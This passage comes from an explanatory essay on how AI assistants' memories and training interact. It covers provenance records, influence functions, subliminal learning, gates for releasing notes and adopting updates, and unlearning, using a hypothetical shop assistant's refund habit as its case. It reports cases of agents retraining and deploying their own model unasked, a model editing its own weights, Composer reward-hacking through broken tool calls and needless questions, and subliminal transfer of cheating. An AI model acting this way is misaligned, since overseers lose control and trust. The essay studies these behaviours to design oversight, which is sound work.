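| Watermarks (*PoLO*) | Somebody did the work of training | Small image and text classifiers | 1.5–10% of the training cost |
| Proof of a score (Liang and colleagues) | The committed model reaches the stated score | Language models of up to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds, for the parts of the calculation it covers |

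Complete openness would make most of this unnecessary. *OPEN-1B* (2026) releases a model with its data, training recipe and full sequence of calculations, so that many volunteers can verify the whole run by each checking a few steps. A shop couldn't do the same, because it can't publish its customers' complaints.

For an adapter, the most practical check may be to train it again. Choi and colleagues reject full retraining as far too expensive for large models, but 900 steps on a small set of weights takes little compute. The new adapter's weights won't exactly match the old one's, so the auditor would compare how the two behave on the same refund requests, ideally over several training runs with different seeds. If the original offers far more refunds than any of the retrained adapters, the record is probably incomplete.

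### Tracing behaviour back to training data

If the weights revealed which items had shaped them, nobody would need a record. Data attribution tries to work this out after training. Its best-known tool, the influence function, comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. It estimates how the model's loss on one reply would change if a given training item had counted for slightly more:

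influence of item z on reply t ≈ −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how the loss on the training item z changes as each weight changes, and so which way training on that item pushes the weights. ∇L(t) is the gradient for the reply t that the manager wants to explain. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the total training loss curves. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the push in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrains the weights. If the two gradients still point in similar directions after this, the item made the reply more likely.

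Suppose a model has a single weight, the gradient is −2 for a March chat and −3 for a July refund offer, and the curvature is 4. The chat's influence on the offer is then −(−3 × ¼ × −2) = −1.5. The negative sign means that giving the chat more weight in training would lower the loss on the offer, so the chat supports the offer. Removing that chat from a set of 9,600 would raise the loss by about 1.5/9,600, or 0.00016. Removing 1,180 chats with the same influence would raise it by about 0.18, though the formula is an approximation that becomes less reliable as the change gets larger.

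A real adapter with 10 million weights has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The theory also assumes that training has settled at the lowest point of a smooth valley, but developers usually stop training before then. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic still managed to estimate influences in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. However, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings tested. Li and colleagues attributed this to the approximations, the uncertain end point of fine-tuning, and the fact that a change in the weights doesn't reliably correspond to a change in behaviour.

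Better approximations might fix some of this, but they wouldn't replace the record, because nobody can calculate the gradient of a chat that wasn't kept. Forgeability is a harder problem. If two different sets of chats can produce nearly the same weights, analyzing the weights alone can't show which set the vendor used. Attribution is more useful alongside a record. The vendor could rank the 9,600 chats by estimated influence on refund offers, retrain without the top few hundred, and check whether the model offers refunds less often.

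### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a complete list of training texts can hide what a model will learn from them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. Researchers told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and then had it continue rows of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. Asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats, with replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers also found it in small models from the Qwen and Gemma families. (LoRA is the usual method for training adapters.)

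*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that earlier work traced the transfer to a few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would have predicted different tokens, the units a model reads and writes. Masking those positions during training removed most of the effect.

The effect depends strongly on which model wrote the data. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for cats, dogs and tigers in both directions between a Qwen model and an OLMo model. Across the six tests, the largest rise in the preference rate was from 11.9% to 13.2%, and the rate fell in four. The same data can therefore pass a trait to one student model but not to another.

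Skills and other behaviours can pass from teacher to student this way, as well as a fondness for animals. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and trained a student on the answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. They trained another teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student that saw only the teacher's number sequences then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names, and for none with male names. In chess games that the model could win only by cheating, students trained on a cheating teacher's numbers tried to cheat 58.3% of the time, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

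Besides text, the French and chess students received the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens at each position, which ordinary chat logs don't contain. The letter-counting student learned from text alone, so its training was closer to what the kitchen shop's vendor did. But when Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on a skill entirely new to the student, predicting the outputs of a small random network, a student trained on text alone learned the answer format but not the skill.

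The shop meets the main condition, since the vendor trained the adapter on the same base model that wrote the chats. The notes in the assistant's context also played much the same role as the instruction about cats. If the vendor tried to keep the refund habit out by dropping every chat that ended in a refund, it would remove at most 214 of the 1,180 chats with the lesson, according to the shop's log. The model had the lesson in its context while it answered in the remaining chats, at least 966 of them, and training on these might pass some trace of the lesson to the adapter. Nobody has tested this. The effect could well be too small to matter, because the cat instruction was forceful and applied to all of the student's data, whereas the refund lesson was one of several notes in about an eighth of the chats.

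Testing for the exact trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 favourite colours and found that students often became more likely to name a related colour as well. By analogy, the vendor should check whether the adapter makes the model offer discounts and replacements more readily, as well as refunds. The vendor could also use the method in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, which identifies such traits directly from an adapter's weights and the base model, without the training data.

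The record therefore needs a field for the generating model, separate from the one for the parent checkpoint. It should list the model's base, any adapter attached to it, and the instructions and notes in its context. Suppose that in September the vendor scraps the June adapter and trains a new one from the original base model, using chats the assistant wrote in July and August with the June adapter attached. The parent field would list only the base model, so an auditor could find the link between the two adapters only in the generating-model field.

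## When may stored experience be used for training, and who decides?

The refund lesson went into the June training without anyone deciding that it should, and nobody decided afterwards whether to keep the March note in the memory store. The shop's manager wants someone to make both decisions before the vendor trains its September adapter.

Admitting stored experience to training and releasing the notes afterward require different evidence. People can judge before training whether a set of chats is worth learning from, but they can't know until training is over whether the weights have learned a lesson well enough that the note is no longer needed. An operator who treats these decisions as one step removes notes based on training that may not have worked.

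### Admission in ENGRAM

In *ENGRAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that makes the two decisions separately for each skill an agent practises, such as picking the right size and colour in an online shop. Each stored record includes the skill, the task and conditions in which the example applies, the agent's steps, the outcome, and the source. Some records come from the student, the small model that will be trained. Others come from a teacher, a stronger model that demonstrates tasks at which the student is weak.

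The software admits a skill to training under this rule:

admit if (m ≥ m_min and n ≥ n_min and r) or d ≥ d_min

The student's mastery of the skill, m, is an estimate between 0 and 1 based on its test results, and n is the number of stored successes and failures. The condition r holds if the skill has never been through training, or if mastery has risen enough since the last training. The other half of the rule uses the number of successful teacher demonstrations, d, instead of mastery, and two demonstrations were enough in the experiments.

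A student model that always fails at a skill has no successes of its own to learn from, so a rule based on mastery alone would exclude from training the skills it most needs. When Yang and colleagues used such a rule, scores fell on all six of their benchmarks. The largest drop, from 90.3% to 85.8%, was on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world.

Two demonstrations is a weak requirement, though, and d counts stored records rather than separate episodes. A single good run would meet it if the software stored that run as two records, much as one customer's remark became "support: 3" in the merged lesson.

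Training then adjusts an adapter to make the recorded actions more likely:

loss = −average of log p(a | x, c)

Here a is the recorded action, x is the task, c is guidance from the memory store, and p is the probability the model assigns to the action. The loss falls as p rises. ENGRAM leaves the guidance in its training examples, whereas the kitchen shop's vendor left it out in June, so ENGRAM's adapter may learn to do the task only when the guidance is present. Somebody therefore has to test the model without the guidance after training.

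### The release test

Before training, the software sets aside some successful examples as probes, test questions that stay out of the training batch. Afterwards it runs them under two conditions:

A_W = share correct with the new weights and the memory store switched off

A_M = share correct with the old weights and the memory store switched on

release if A_W − A_M ≥ δ and A_W > α

The skill must also have at least one probe and have contributed at least one usable training example. The margin δ can be slightly negative, to allow a small loss in exchange for no longer needing the notes. The floor α guards against cases where the old system was so poor that beating it means little.

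Both conditions mattered when Yang and colleagues tested five question-answering skills with a minimum score of 50%. For parsing complex questions, the new weights scored below the old model with its notes, so the notes stayed. For questions with several answers, the new weights scored higher than the old model but did not reach the minimum, so those notes stayed too. The other three skills met both conditions.

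In the manager's two-by-two table, the test compares Y10 with Y01 and leaves out Y11, the new weights with memory on. A skill can therefore pass even if its notes would still help. On all six benchmarks, the trained model without notes beat the frozen model with notes by 0.9 to 3.9 points, but the full system, which still used notes for some skills, scored another 2.2 to 5.2 points higher. A pass is good evidence that the system has lost little by replacing the notes with training, but it doesn't show that the notes have become useless.

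Some decisions also rested on very few probes. In one run, the new weights passed two of five probes for bridge reasoning, while the old model with notes passed four, and the software kept the records. After another round of training, the new weights passed three and the old model with notes passed two, and the software released records for that skill. But a model with a 50% chance of passing each probe would pass at least three of five half the time.

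### The cost of releasing notes too early

HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. In one, the model has to identify a coach's former assistant before it can look for the university whose athletics hall of fame includes that person. Yang and colleagues trained one adapter, then tried four policies for the same 600 records on the same held-out questions. The score, F1, measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, from 0 to 100.

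| Policy after training | Records still retrievable | F1 | Difference from keeping all (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all records | 600 | 71.1 | – |
| Release at once | 13 | 66.8 | −4.3 (−4.6 to −4.0) |
| Release at random | 269 | 67.6 | −3.5 (−3.9 to −3.1) |
| Release only after the test | 269 | 70.9 | −0.2 (−0.6 to 0.2) |

Although training had already used the records, releasing them at once still lowered performance by 4.3 points. The random policy kept twenty times as many records but recovered less than one of those points, so it matters a great deal which skills keep their notes. Verified release lowered performance by 0.2 points. The interval is compatible with a small loss or a small gain, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that release causes no loss.

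These results come from one adapter, trained once, on a model with 8 billion weights. The intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. Of the 600 records, 584 came from the benchmark's official training answers and only 16 from the original store of experience. A shop's chats have no answer key, so I expect release decisions there to be much less reliable.

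The savings are mixed as well. On ALFWorld, the full system used 42.8% fewer input tokens than the frozen model with notes, but took 66 seconds per task instead of 44. The kitchen shop would save almost nothing by releasing a seven-word note, so it can wait for better evidence.

### How a bad lesson passes

Suppose the vendor had run ENGRAM in June and counted a chat as a success when the customer gave four or five stars. The assistant had handled many chats about complaints and received high ratings for them, so the skill would have met the mastery requirement. The probes would also have come from well-rated chats, and the "correct" answer to each would have been whatever the assistant did at the time, often offering a refund.

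The test checks whether the weights have learned a lesson, not whether the lesson is good. If the adapter had learned the habit better, it would have scored higher and the March note would have dropped out of the search results sooner.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures task behaviour and doesn't establish privacy, factual reliability or safety. An adapter that had memorised a customer's address could pass as easily as one that hadn't. (Release doesn't erase the records either, since they move to an archive.)

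A better total can also hide new failures. In a separate run with 100 shopping tasks, ENGRAM completed 47 and the base model 44. ENGRAM completed 14 tasks that the base model failed, but failed 11 that the base model completed. Chance could easily produce such a split, and anyone whose purchase was among the 11 would have been better off with the base model.

### A gate for changes that a system proposes

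Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out a stricter test for any change that an agent generates for itself, from a rewritten prompt to new weights. The operator has to name in advance what should improve and what must not get worse. A change passes if it meets three conditions:

- It improves at least one main objective by a worthwhile margin, compared with the version now in use.
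- It leaves no protected capability more than a set amount below a fixed reference version.
- It passes every mandatory check, such as limits on data access, whatever its scores.

For the September adapter, the main objective might be answering product questions correctly, and the protected capability might be refusing refunds that the policy doesn't allow. A mandatory check could bar customers' addresses from the training data. ENGRAM's release test has no equivalent of the protected capability or the mandatory check.

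Data used to choose a change can't also be used for its final audit. Suppose the vendor trains 20 adapters that each handle 80% of requests correctly, and tests each on 100 requests. If chance affects each answer independently, the scores will typically vary by about four percentage points either way, and the best will be about 87%. On 100 fresh requests, the adapter with that score would get about 80%, because it is no better than the others.

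Lonkar therefore reserves a set of audit requests that nobody uses until the vendor has finalized the adapter, the measures and the margins. If the vendor adjusts the adapter after seeing the result, the new version needs another unused set.

Learning agents seem to have trouble choosing good updates in practice. In the trading benchmark by Lin and colleagues, they generated candidate skills that produced substantial gains on held-out tests, but the updates they selected consistently fell short of those gains.

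The statistical part of the gate replaces the measured improvement with a pessimistic estimate, L:

L = d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − w − √(8 ln(1/c) / m)

The everyday scorer, often another model, measures an average improvement of d over n audit requests. It may score the new version too highly because of its style, so a more trustworthy procedure, such as a panel of human reviewers, checks its scores on m separate requests. On average, the scorer overstates the improvement by w. The two square roots allow for chance variation in each sample, and e and c are the accepted risks of error.

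Suppose an adapter appears to raise correct answers by 20 percentage points, the scorer overstates the gain by 3 points, and the team requires a gain of 5. With 5,000 requests in each sample and the error settings from one of Lonkar's examples, L = 20 − 4.6 − 3 − 9.2 = 3.2 points, which is below the required 5. With 20,000 requests in each sample, L = 20 − 2.3 − 3 − 4.6 = 10.1 points, so the adapter passes.

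Each further candidate gets a smaller share of the total risk α:

e = c = 3α / (π² j² R)

R is the number of tests and j is the candidate's position in the sequence. The shares add up to α however long the sequence runs, so with α at 5%, the chance of ever accepting a change that fails the stated requirements is at most 5%. This holds only if the samples are independent and representative and the trusted procedure measures the right thing.

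The tests need a lot of data. In one of Lonkar's examples, being confident of passing a change that beats its margin by ten points takes 84,564 requests per test for the first candidate and 231,929 for the hundredth. The kitchen shop has 500 chats a day, so the first candidate would use up 169 days of chats, and four-fifths of them would need the trusted scorer. Lonkar accepts that the formula is conservative and mentions more efficient alternatives.

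Lonkar tested the gate only in simulation, running 3,000 campaigns of ten candidates each for every setting. When the scorer rated changes 25 points too high, a gate without the correction accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 campaigns, while the corrected gate accepted none. But with samples of 5,000, the corrected gate also rejected between a quarter and a half of the good changes. In another simulation, the checking sample was unrepresentative and revealed only 5 of the 25 points of error, and the corrected gate accepted a harmful change in every campaign.

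The shop can't provide the full guarantee, but it can maintain the separation. It could write 400 requests, keep them from everyone who works on the adapter, and use them once to measure that adapter's success rate to within about four percentage points.

The fixed reference serves the same purpose as Tallam's profile of an agent's original behaviour. If the shop replaces the reference, the new one has to pass its own comparison with the old, and the permitted losses add up. If the shop allows a loss of three points for the current version and one point for each of four replacements, the assistant could end up as much as seven points below the original, and the shop would know this limit in advance.

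### What rollback can't undo

A change that passes the audit still has to work with real customers. Lonkar recommends trying it on a small share of traffic (a canary deployment), with limits the operator sets beforehand and a named person who can stop the trial. The adapter must not change during the trial, because customers would then be using a version nobody had audited.

Suppose the September adapter handles 5% of the shop's chats and pays 30 wrong refunds before anyone notices. The vendor can restore the old adapter in minutes, but this doesn't recover the money or cancel the assistant's promises to customers. Lonkar says more generally that rollback restores a configuration and can't reverse actions outside it.

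Restoring the old adapter won't remove the notes the assistant wrote during the trial, so the manager also needs a snapshot of the memory store from the day before the trial began.

For an agent that can change records or trigger payments, Lonkar suggests a trial in which its actions take no effect, or one in which a person approves them. The second would suit the shop, where staff could approve each refund for the first two weeks. The log of refunds they rejected would be useful evidence for or against the adapter.

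### Retraining that nobody requested

All these arrangements assume that a person decides to train the model. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security lab Irregular, describes an experiment in which no person made that decision.

One open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download) powered both an application that translated plain English into an invented query language and the coding agent that maintained the application. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, it was a Qwen model from Alibaba. At first the application scored 0% on test queries.

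The experimenters told the agent that users kept getting wrong answers and asked it to make sure the application handled their queries. They gave it full shell access, which let it run any command on the machine, and said nothing about training. The agent traced the errors to the shared model, fine-tuned it, and deployed the new version, which then powered both the application and future instances of the agent.

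Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and to training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Irregular found that capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the files suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

The model didn't know the invented language, a human engineer might well have chosen to train it, and the experimenters had left every necessary tool available, so it would be a stretch to call this disobedience. But retraining had effects beyond the repair. In further tests, a retrained model could reproduce sensitive information from its training data without access to the source, and retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned earlier. These changes affected every service that ran on the shared model.

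### Separate permission to train and to deploy

Irregular argues that training and deployment may each be legitimate, but together they can produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. An agent allowed to fix an application therefore shouldn't automatically be allowed to train the model behind it. Permission to train the model shouldn't include permission to deploy the result.

Taking away the training tools isn't enough to stop a model from changing its own weights. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports on *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a preprint from six US universities in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly. The model had a set of graded maths problems to practise on and a workspace with the training tools switched off. It could test an edit on itself up to 20 times before submitting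 or withdrawing it.

The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Eight sessions under one procedure produced three submitted edits and five withdrawals, and one of the three edits gained only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. The result covers only mathematics and one model family. The Rio Times had found no independent replication by late November 2026. The researchers want a person to approve every model that another model has made this way.

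Such an edit has no training set, so a rule about training data wouldn't cover it, but a check at deployment would. If the server loads only weights that an authorised person has signed, an unapproved version can't reach customers, whether it came from training or from direct editing. The agent must not have access to the signing key or be able to switch off the check. An instruction not to deploy would be much weaker. Lonkar similarly recommends fixed technical controls for requirements that nobody may break, and warns against relying on a learned classifier alone to enforce them.

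For the September adapter, the shop and the vendor could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Admit chats to training | The shop's manager | The selection rule, the notes in context, and a check on whether the shop owed each refund |
| Train an adapter | The vendor's engineer | The approved list of chats, and a workspace that serves no customers |
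| Put the adapter into service | The vendor's release manager and the shop's manager | Results on unused requests, with the shop's current notes switched on |
| Release a note from the store | The shop's manager | A comparison with and without the note, on enough requests |
| Stop the trial and roll back | Whoever is on duty at either firm | Limits agreed in advance, the old adapter and a snapshot of the store |

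The vendor can tell whether training worked, but only the shop knows whether it owed those customers a refund. This is the main reason to let the shop decide which chats are used for training. The manager could use the retrieval log to exclude every chat that had the refund lesson in context, or could admit only the ones where staff confirmed the refund was due.

### A product that retrains every five hours

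Some products change too often for a person to approve each version. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding agent, Composer, on live use and says it produces a new checkpoint every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the company's account to March 2026. In each cycle, software collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current checkpoint, turns them into reward signals and updates the weights. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* (2026) reports that each checkpoint goes through evaluations before it ships.

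Cursor used a similar loop for Tab, the model that suggests code as a programmer types. Rolling out a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

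For Composer 1.5, a summary on daily.dev reports that the agent's edits survived 2.28% more often, complaints in follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. It also reports that in live use the model learned to produce broken tool calls, which helped it avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Presumably it put them off because an edit it hadn't made couldn't count against it. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score should measure. The refund habit is a milder case, since early refunds earned good ratings whether or not the shop owed them.

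Cursor has a good reason to train on live use, since simulated users behave differently from real ones and training on real work avoids that error. It collects the data for each checkpoint by deploying the previous one, so training and deployment can't wait for separate approval each time. At five hours per cycle, a reviewer could face 33 versions a week.

A workable substitute is standing approval with limits. People approve the reward rule, the sources of data, the tests that every checkpoint must pass and the results that automatically stop the cycle. Any change to these needs fresh approval. Lonkar doesn't require a person to approve every low-impact update either, but does call for human review when a change could have serious effects. Both of Composer's faults came from exploiting the reward signal, so reviewers should give most of their attention to the reward rule. They also need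 regular samples of real sessions, because tests of finished code may not reveal that the agent has started asking pointless questions.

The full statistical gate would be hard to run at this speed even for a company with so much data. With a new checkpoint every five hours, the hundredth arrives in three weeks. By then, each test in Lonkar's example would require 185,543 comparisons with the trusted scorer, or more than ten a second to finish within the five-hour cycle. Software that runs the code and checks the result might keep up, but human reviewers couldn't.

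Cursor's schedule would make little sense for the kitchen shop. The shop has about 100 chats in five hours, and staff may need days to establish whether a refund was due. Until then, the only training signal is the customer's rating.

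## Can a lesson be deleted after it has been trained in?

In August, before the vendor trains its next adapter, a customer asks the kitchen shop to delete everything it knows about her. On 9 May she had told the assistant that she was pregnant and could no longer lift the cast-iron pan she had just bought. The assistant offered a refund, and she gave the chat five stars, which put it among the 9,600 chats in the June training set.

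The manager can delete the chat quickly, but the shop's software has already summarised it, added a line to the customer's file ("suggest light pans"), and scheduled a message to her for September about a new aluminium range.

| Where her information remains | How to remove it | What can go wrong without lineage |
|---|---|---|
| The chat of 9 May | Delete the record | Little, if staff can find it |
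| Summaries, and the note in her file | Delete them, or rebuild them from other chats | A search for "pregnant" misses "suggest light pans" |
| The planned September message | Cancel it | It mentions only a pan, so nobody connects it with the chat |
| Snapshots of the memory store | Delete her entries there too | A later rollback brings them back |
| The vendor's training archive | Delete the vendor's copy of the chat | The chat goes into the next training run |
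| The June adapter | Retrain it without the chat, or attempt unlearning | The vendor can't tell whether it used the chat |
| Later adapters | Check for chats written with the June adapter attached | The new training list omits her chat, so the link is invisible |

A released record can stay in an archive, as it does in ENGRAM, so removing her note from the search results wouldn't count as deletion. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of deletion for conversations with language models, which covers the matching content and every later message derived from it. Software can find those messages only if it has recorded where each one came from.

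### Deleting only the original record

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when software deletes the original record and leaves the summary. Without changing the model's weights, they gave an agent an invented secret, let the software summarize the agent's memory, and then deleted the message containing the secret. A matching agent went through the same steps without receiving the secret, so that a lucky guess wouldn't count as a leak.

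A single direct question recovered the deleted secret from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in about two thirds of cases, and never from the matching agent. This isn't very surprising, because the summary repeated the original text word for word and the software put all of it in the prompt. A second, more informative experiment split each secret into three parts, stored them in separate records, and gave the model the rule for combining them. No record held the whole secret, so a search of the memory store for it would have found nothing, but three models still reconstructed it in 62–99% of cases.

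When the software used lineage records to find every summary made from the deleted message and removed or rebuilt each one, recovery fell to zero. The test was designed to have complete lineage records, which are rare in real systems.

Saleh and colleagues also found that scoring software can miss a leak. Some models gave the correct secret in a part of the reply that the software didn't check, so it recorded a failure to recover the secret. An auditor who sees a score of zero should therefore read the replies too.

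### Replaying the work without the deleted fact

Besides summaries, an agent in the middle of a task holds plans, half-finished tool calls and a cache of intermediate calculations about the text it has read. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to make such an agent forget, using 280 episodes from three collections of agent tasks. They checked whether the information it was meant to forget appeared in its answers, tool calls or new memories. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

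| Method | Episodes with a leak, by task collection |
|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 86%, 100%, 97% |
| Delete the memory record | 86%, 100%, 97% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38%, 72%, 0% |
| Delete the source text but keep summaries and plans | 84%, 94%, 39% |
| Replay the work without the target | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Deleting the memory record made no difference because the running session already contained the information. A fresh session with no inherited summaries would not have this problem, so these figures don't apply to every deleted memory. Instructing the agent to forget was less effective than it appeared. When Yao and colleagues asked the agent six different questions, at least one revealed the target in every episode they tested. Asking what it had been told to forget revealed it in 87–100% of cases.

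Their most worrying test measured an agent's choices rather than its words. A user stated a preference that ruled out one of two similar service providers, and later withdrew it. An agent that had never received the preference chose the other provider 32% of the time. An agent that had received it chose that provider 100% of the time after the memory record was deleted, and 80% of the time after the source text was deleted. It never mentioned the reason. The kitchen shop's assistant could likewise keep steering the customer towards light pans without mentioning her pregnancy, and a search for leaked text would not detect this.

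Replay brought the figure back to 32%. The method uses lineage to find the step at which the target first entered, restores the agent's state from just before it, and runs the later steps again with the target removed. For a session of T steps, where the target enters at step τ, the number of steps to repeat is:

T − τ + 1

The software repeats 10 steps if the customer mentions her pregnancy at step 31 of a 40-step session, and 39 if she mentions it at step 2. Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no exact method can repeat fewer steps unless it can trace influence word by word. They also tried removing only the target's own words from the cache, but this still leaked in 13–93% of episodes because the calculations for the surrounding words had already used the removed words.

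Replay can't take back a message that a shop's assistant has already sent. It also relies on the assumption that everything after the deleted fact would have stayed the same, but a customer who hadn't mentioned her pregnancy would have had a different conversation. And it covers only the agent's working state, not the weights.

### Why deletion from weights is harder

Training the June adapter took 900 steps of 32 chats each. The customer's chat appeared in three of those steps, once in each pass through the data. Each step started from the weights left by earlier steps, so the chat's first appearance slightly changed every step after it. If the vendor subtracted only the chat's three direct contributions, its effects on the other steps would remain.

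The dependable remedy is to retrain without the chat. Saved checkpoints help less here than they do in a replay. Training goes through the data three times, so her chat first appears somewhere in the first 300 steps, and with a checkpoint every 100 steps the vendor can skip at most 200 of the 900 steps. In 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts, so that a deletion requires retraining on only one part. The vendor could train eight adapters on 1,200 chats each, but each adapter would learn from much less data, and the vendor would have to combine their answers.

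Completely retraining a small adapter is affordable, and it is the best way to meet this customer's request. Completely retraining the full weights of a large model usually isn't affordable, which is a good reason not to train them on customers' chats.

Researchers have therefore looked for approximate methods that change the finished weights. One of the simplest, gradient difference, continues training with this loss:

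loss = L(data to keep) − L(data to forget)

L is the model's loss on each set of answers. Training to lower the whole expression keeps the model's predictions good on the first set and makes them worse on the second. Nothing limits how much worse they can get, so too much of this training can damage the rest of the model.

The refund lesson is harder to remove than one customer's chat. If the manager asked the vendor to delete the five chats from which the software wrote the lesson, the vendor would find none of them in the June training set, which begins on 16 March, because they all date from before 15 March. The lesson reached the adapter through 1,180 later chats that had it in context, and the vendor can trace that link only through the record of what was in context. The vendor could retrain on the other 8,420 chats, but the selection rule would still favour early refunds if customers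 kept rating them highly, so the adapter might relearn the habit from chats that never included the lesson.

### How to tell whether a model has forgotten

Unlearning should leave a model as if it had never trained on the deleted data, so the natural comparison is a model retrained from scratch without that data. The two models should give similar answers about the deleted material and about everything else.

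A lower score on the deleted material can be worse by this standard. Suppose a model answers 90% of exam questions correctly, whether or not it trained on them, and its developer then makes it unlearn 100 of the questions it trained on. A model retrained without those 100 would probably still get about 90 of them right from general knowledge. A score of 40 would mean the developer had taught the model to fail on them, which could reveal which questions were deleted.

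A membership inference attack measures something closer to privacy. The attacker tries to work out which texts were in the model's training data from how well the model predicts them. The usual score, AUC, is 0.5 when the attacker does no better than guessing and 1 when the attacker is always right.

### How reliable unlearning is now

In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied three unlearning methods to two models with 8 billion weights. The models had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and had to forget ten of these authors. The F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

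| Method | Llama: forgotten authors | Llama: other authors | Qwen: forgotten authors | Qwen: other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.8 | 50.2 | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| Gradient difference | 43.5 | 48.7 | 20.9 | 32.0 |
| KL minimisation | 47.9 | 50.4 | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 27.0 | 34.4 | 21.9 | 24.7 |

KL minimisation resembles gradient difference but is meant to keep the model's predictions about other authors close to the original ones. Negative preference optimisation treats the answers to be forgotten as bad examples and makes them less likely. No method removed much about the ten authors without also making the model worse on the other 190. The best method for one model did poorly on the other. KL minimisation hardly affected Llama but cut Qwen's score on both groups by more than half.

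Lin, Xu and colleagues report no score for a model trained without the ten authors. Some words would overlap by chance, so it isn't clear how far a score of 16.8 is from complete forgetting.

The wording of a question can also determine whether unlearning seems to have worked. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights on facts about Harry Potter and US senators. One unlearning method trained the models to give generic answers, and the other directly made the correct answers less likely. The researchers then rewrote questions to mention more people or things closely connected with the subject, without changing what they asked.

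After the first method, adding such names to the questions raised correct answers from 11% to 69%. After the second, adding them lowered correct answers from 13% to 4%, while removing them from other questions raised correct answers from 37% to 62%. Extra names can act as hints, so the rewritten questions may not have been equally difficult. Even so, an auditor who asks each question in only one way could easily approve a model that still knows the answer.

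These models are small by current standards, and results may differ for larger ones. For now, a vendor that claims to have unlearned a customer's data should show tests that ask about the data in many different wordings, and a comparison with a model retrained without it. If the data was used to train an adapter, the vendor could use the retrained version instead of the unlearned one.

### When memory and weights restore each other

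*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "backflow" for information that is deleted from either memory or weights and then returns from the other. The refund lesson could return in either direction. The habit in the June adapter may lead the software to write the March note again after someone deletes it. If the vendor retrains the adapter but keeps the note, new chats will contain early refunds, and the September training may teach the habit to the next adapter.

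Wang and colleagues therefore clean the memory before the weights, so that training doesn't pick up the deleted material from memory. Their software adds the deleted records to a blocklist, follows the links to everything derived from them, and removes anything that has no other source. It then trains the model to respond to the deleted questions much as a randomly initialised model would, while continuing to train it on the other questions. They tested this on a medical model with 8 billion weights, which had to forget 100 exam questions.

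| What they cleaned | Accuracy on deleted questions | Accuracy on unseen questions | Membership attack (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both places gave the best protection against the attack, but the effect on the deleted questions is harder to interpret. Before unlearning, the model did slightly worse on them than on questions it had never seen, so a retrained model would probably score around 90%, not 73%. By that comparison, the model learned to avoid the right answers, which isn't quite the same as forgetting them. The table supports cleaning both places, but it covers only one round of deletion. It doesn't show how often information flows back during months of use, which Wang and colleagues illustrate only with a case study.

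Keeping shared items that have other sources is also risky. If a weekly summary drew on 39 other chats as well as the customer's, it would remain after her deletion request and might still mention her pregnancy. Rebuilding the summary from the other 39 chats, as Saleh and colleagues do, is safer.

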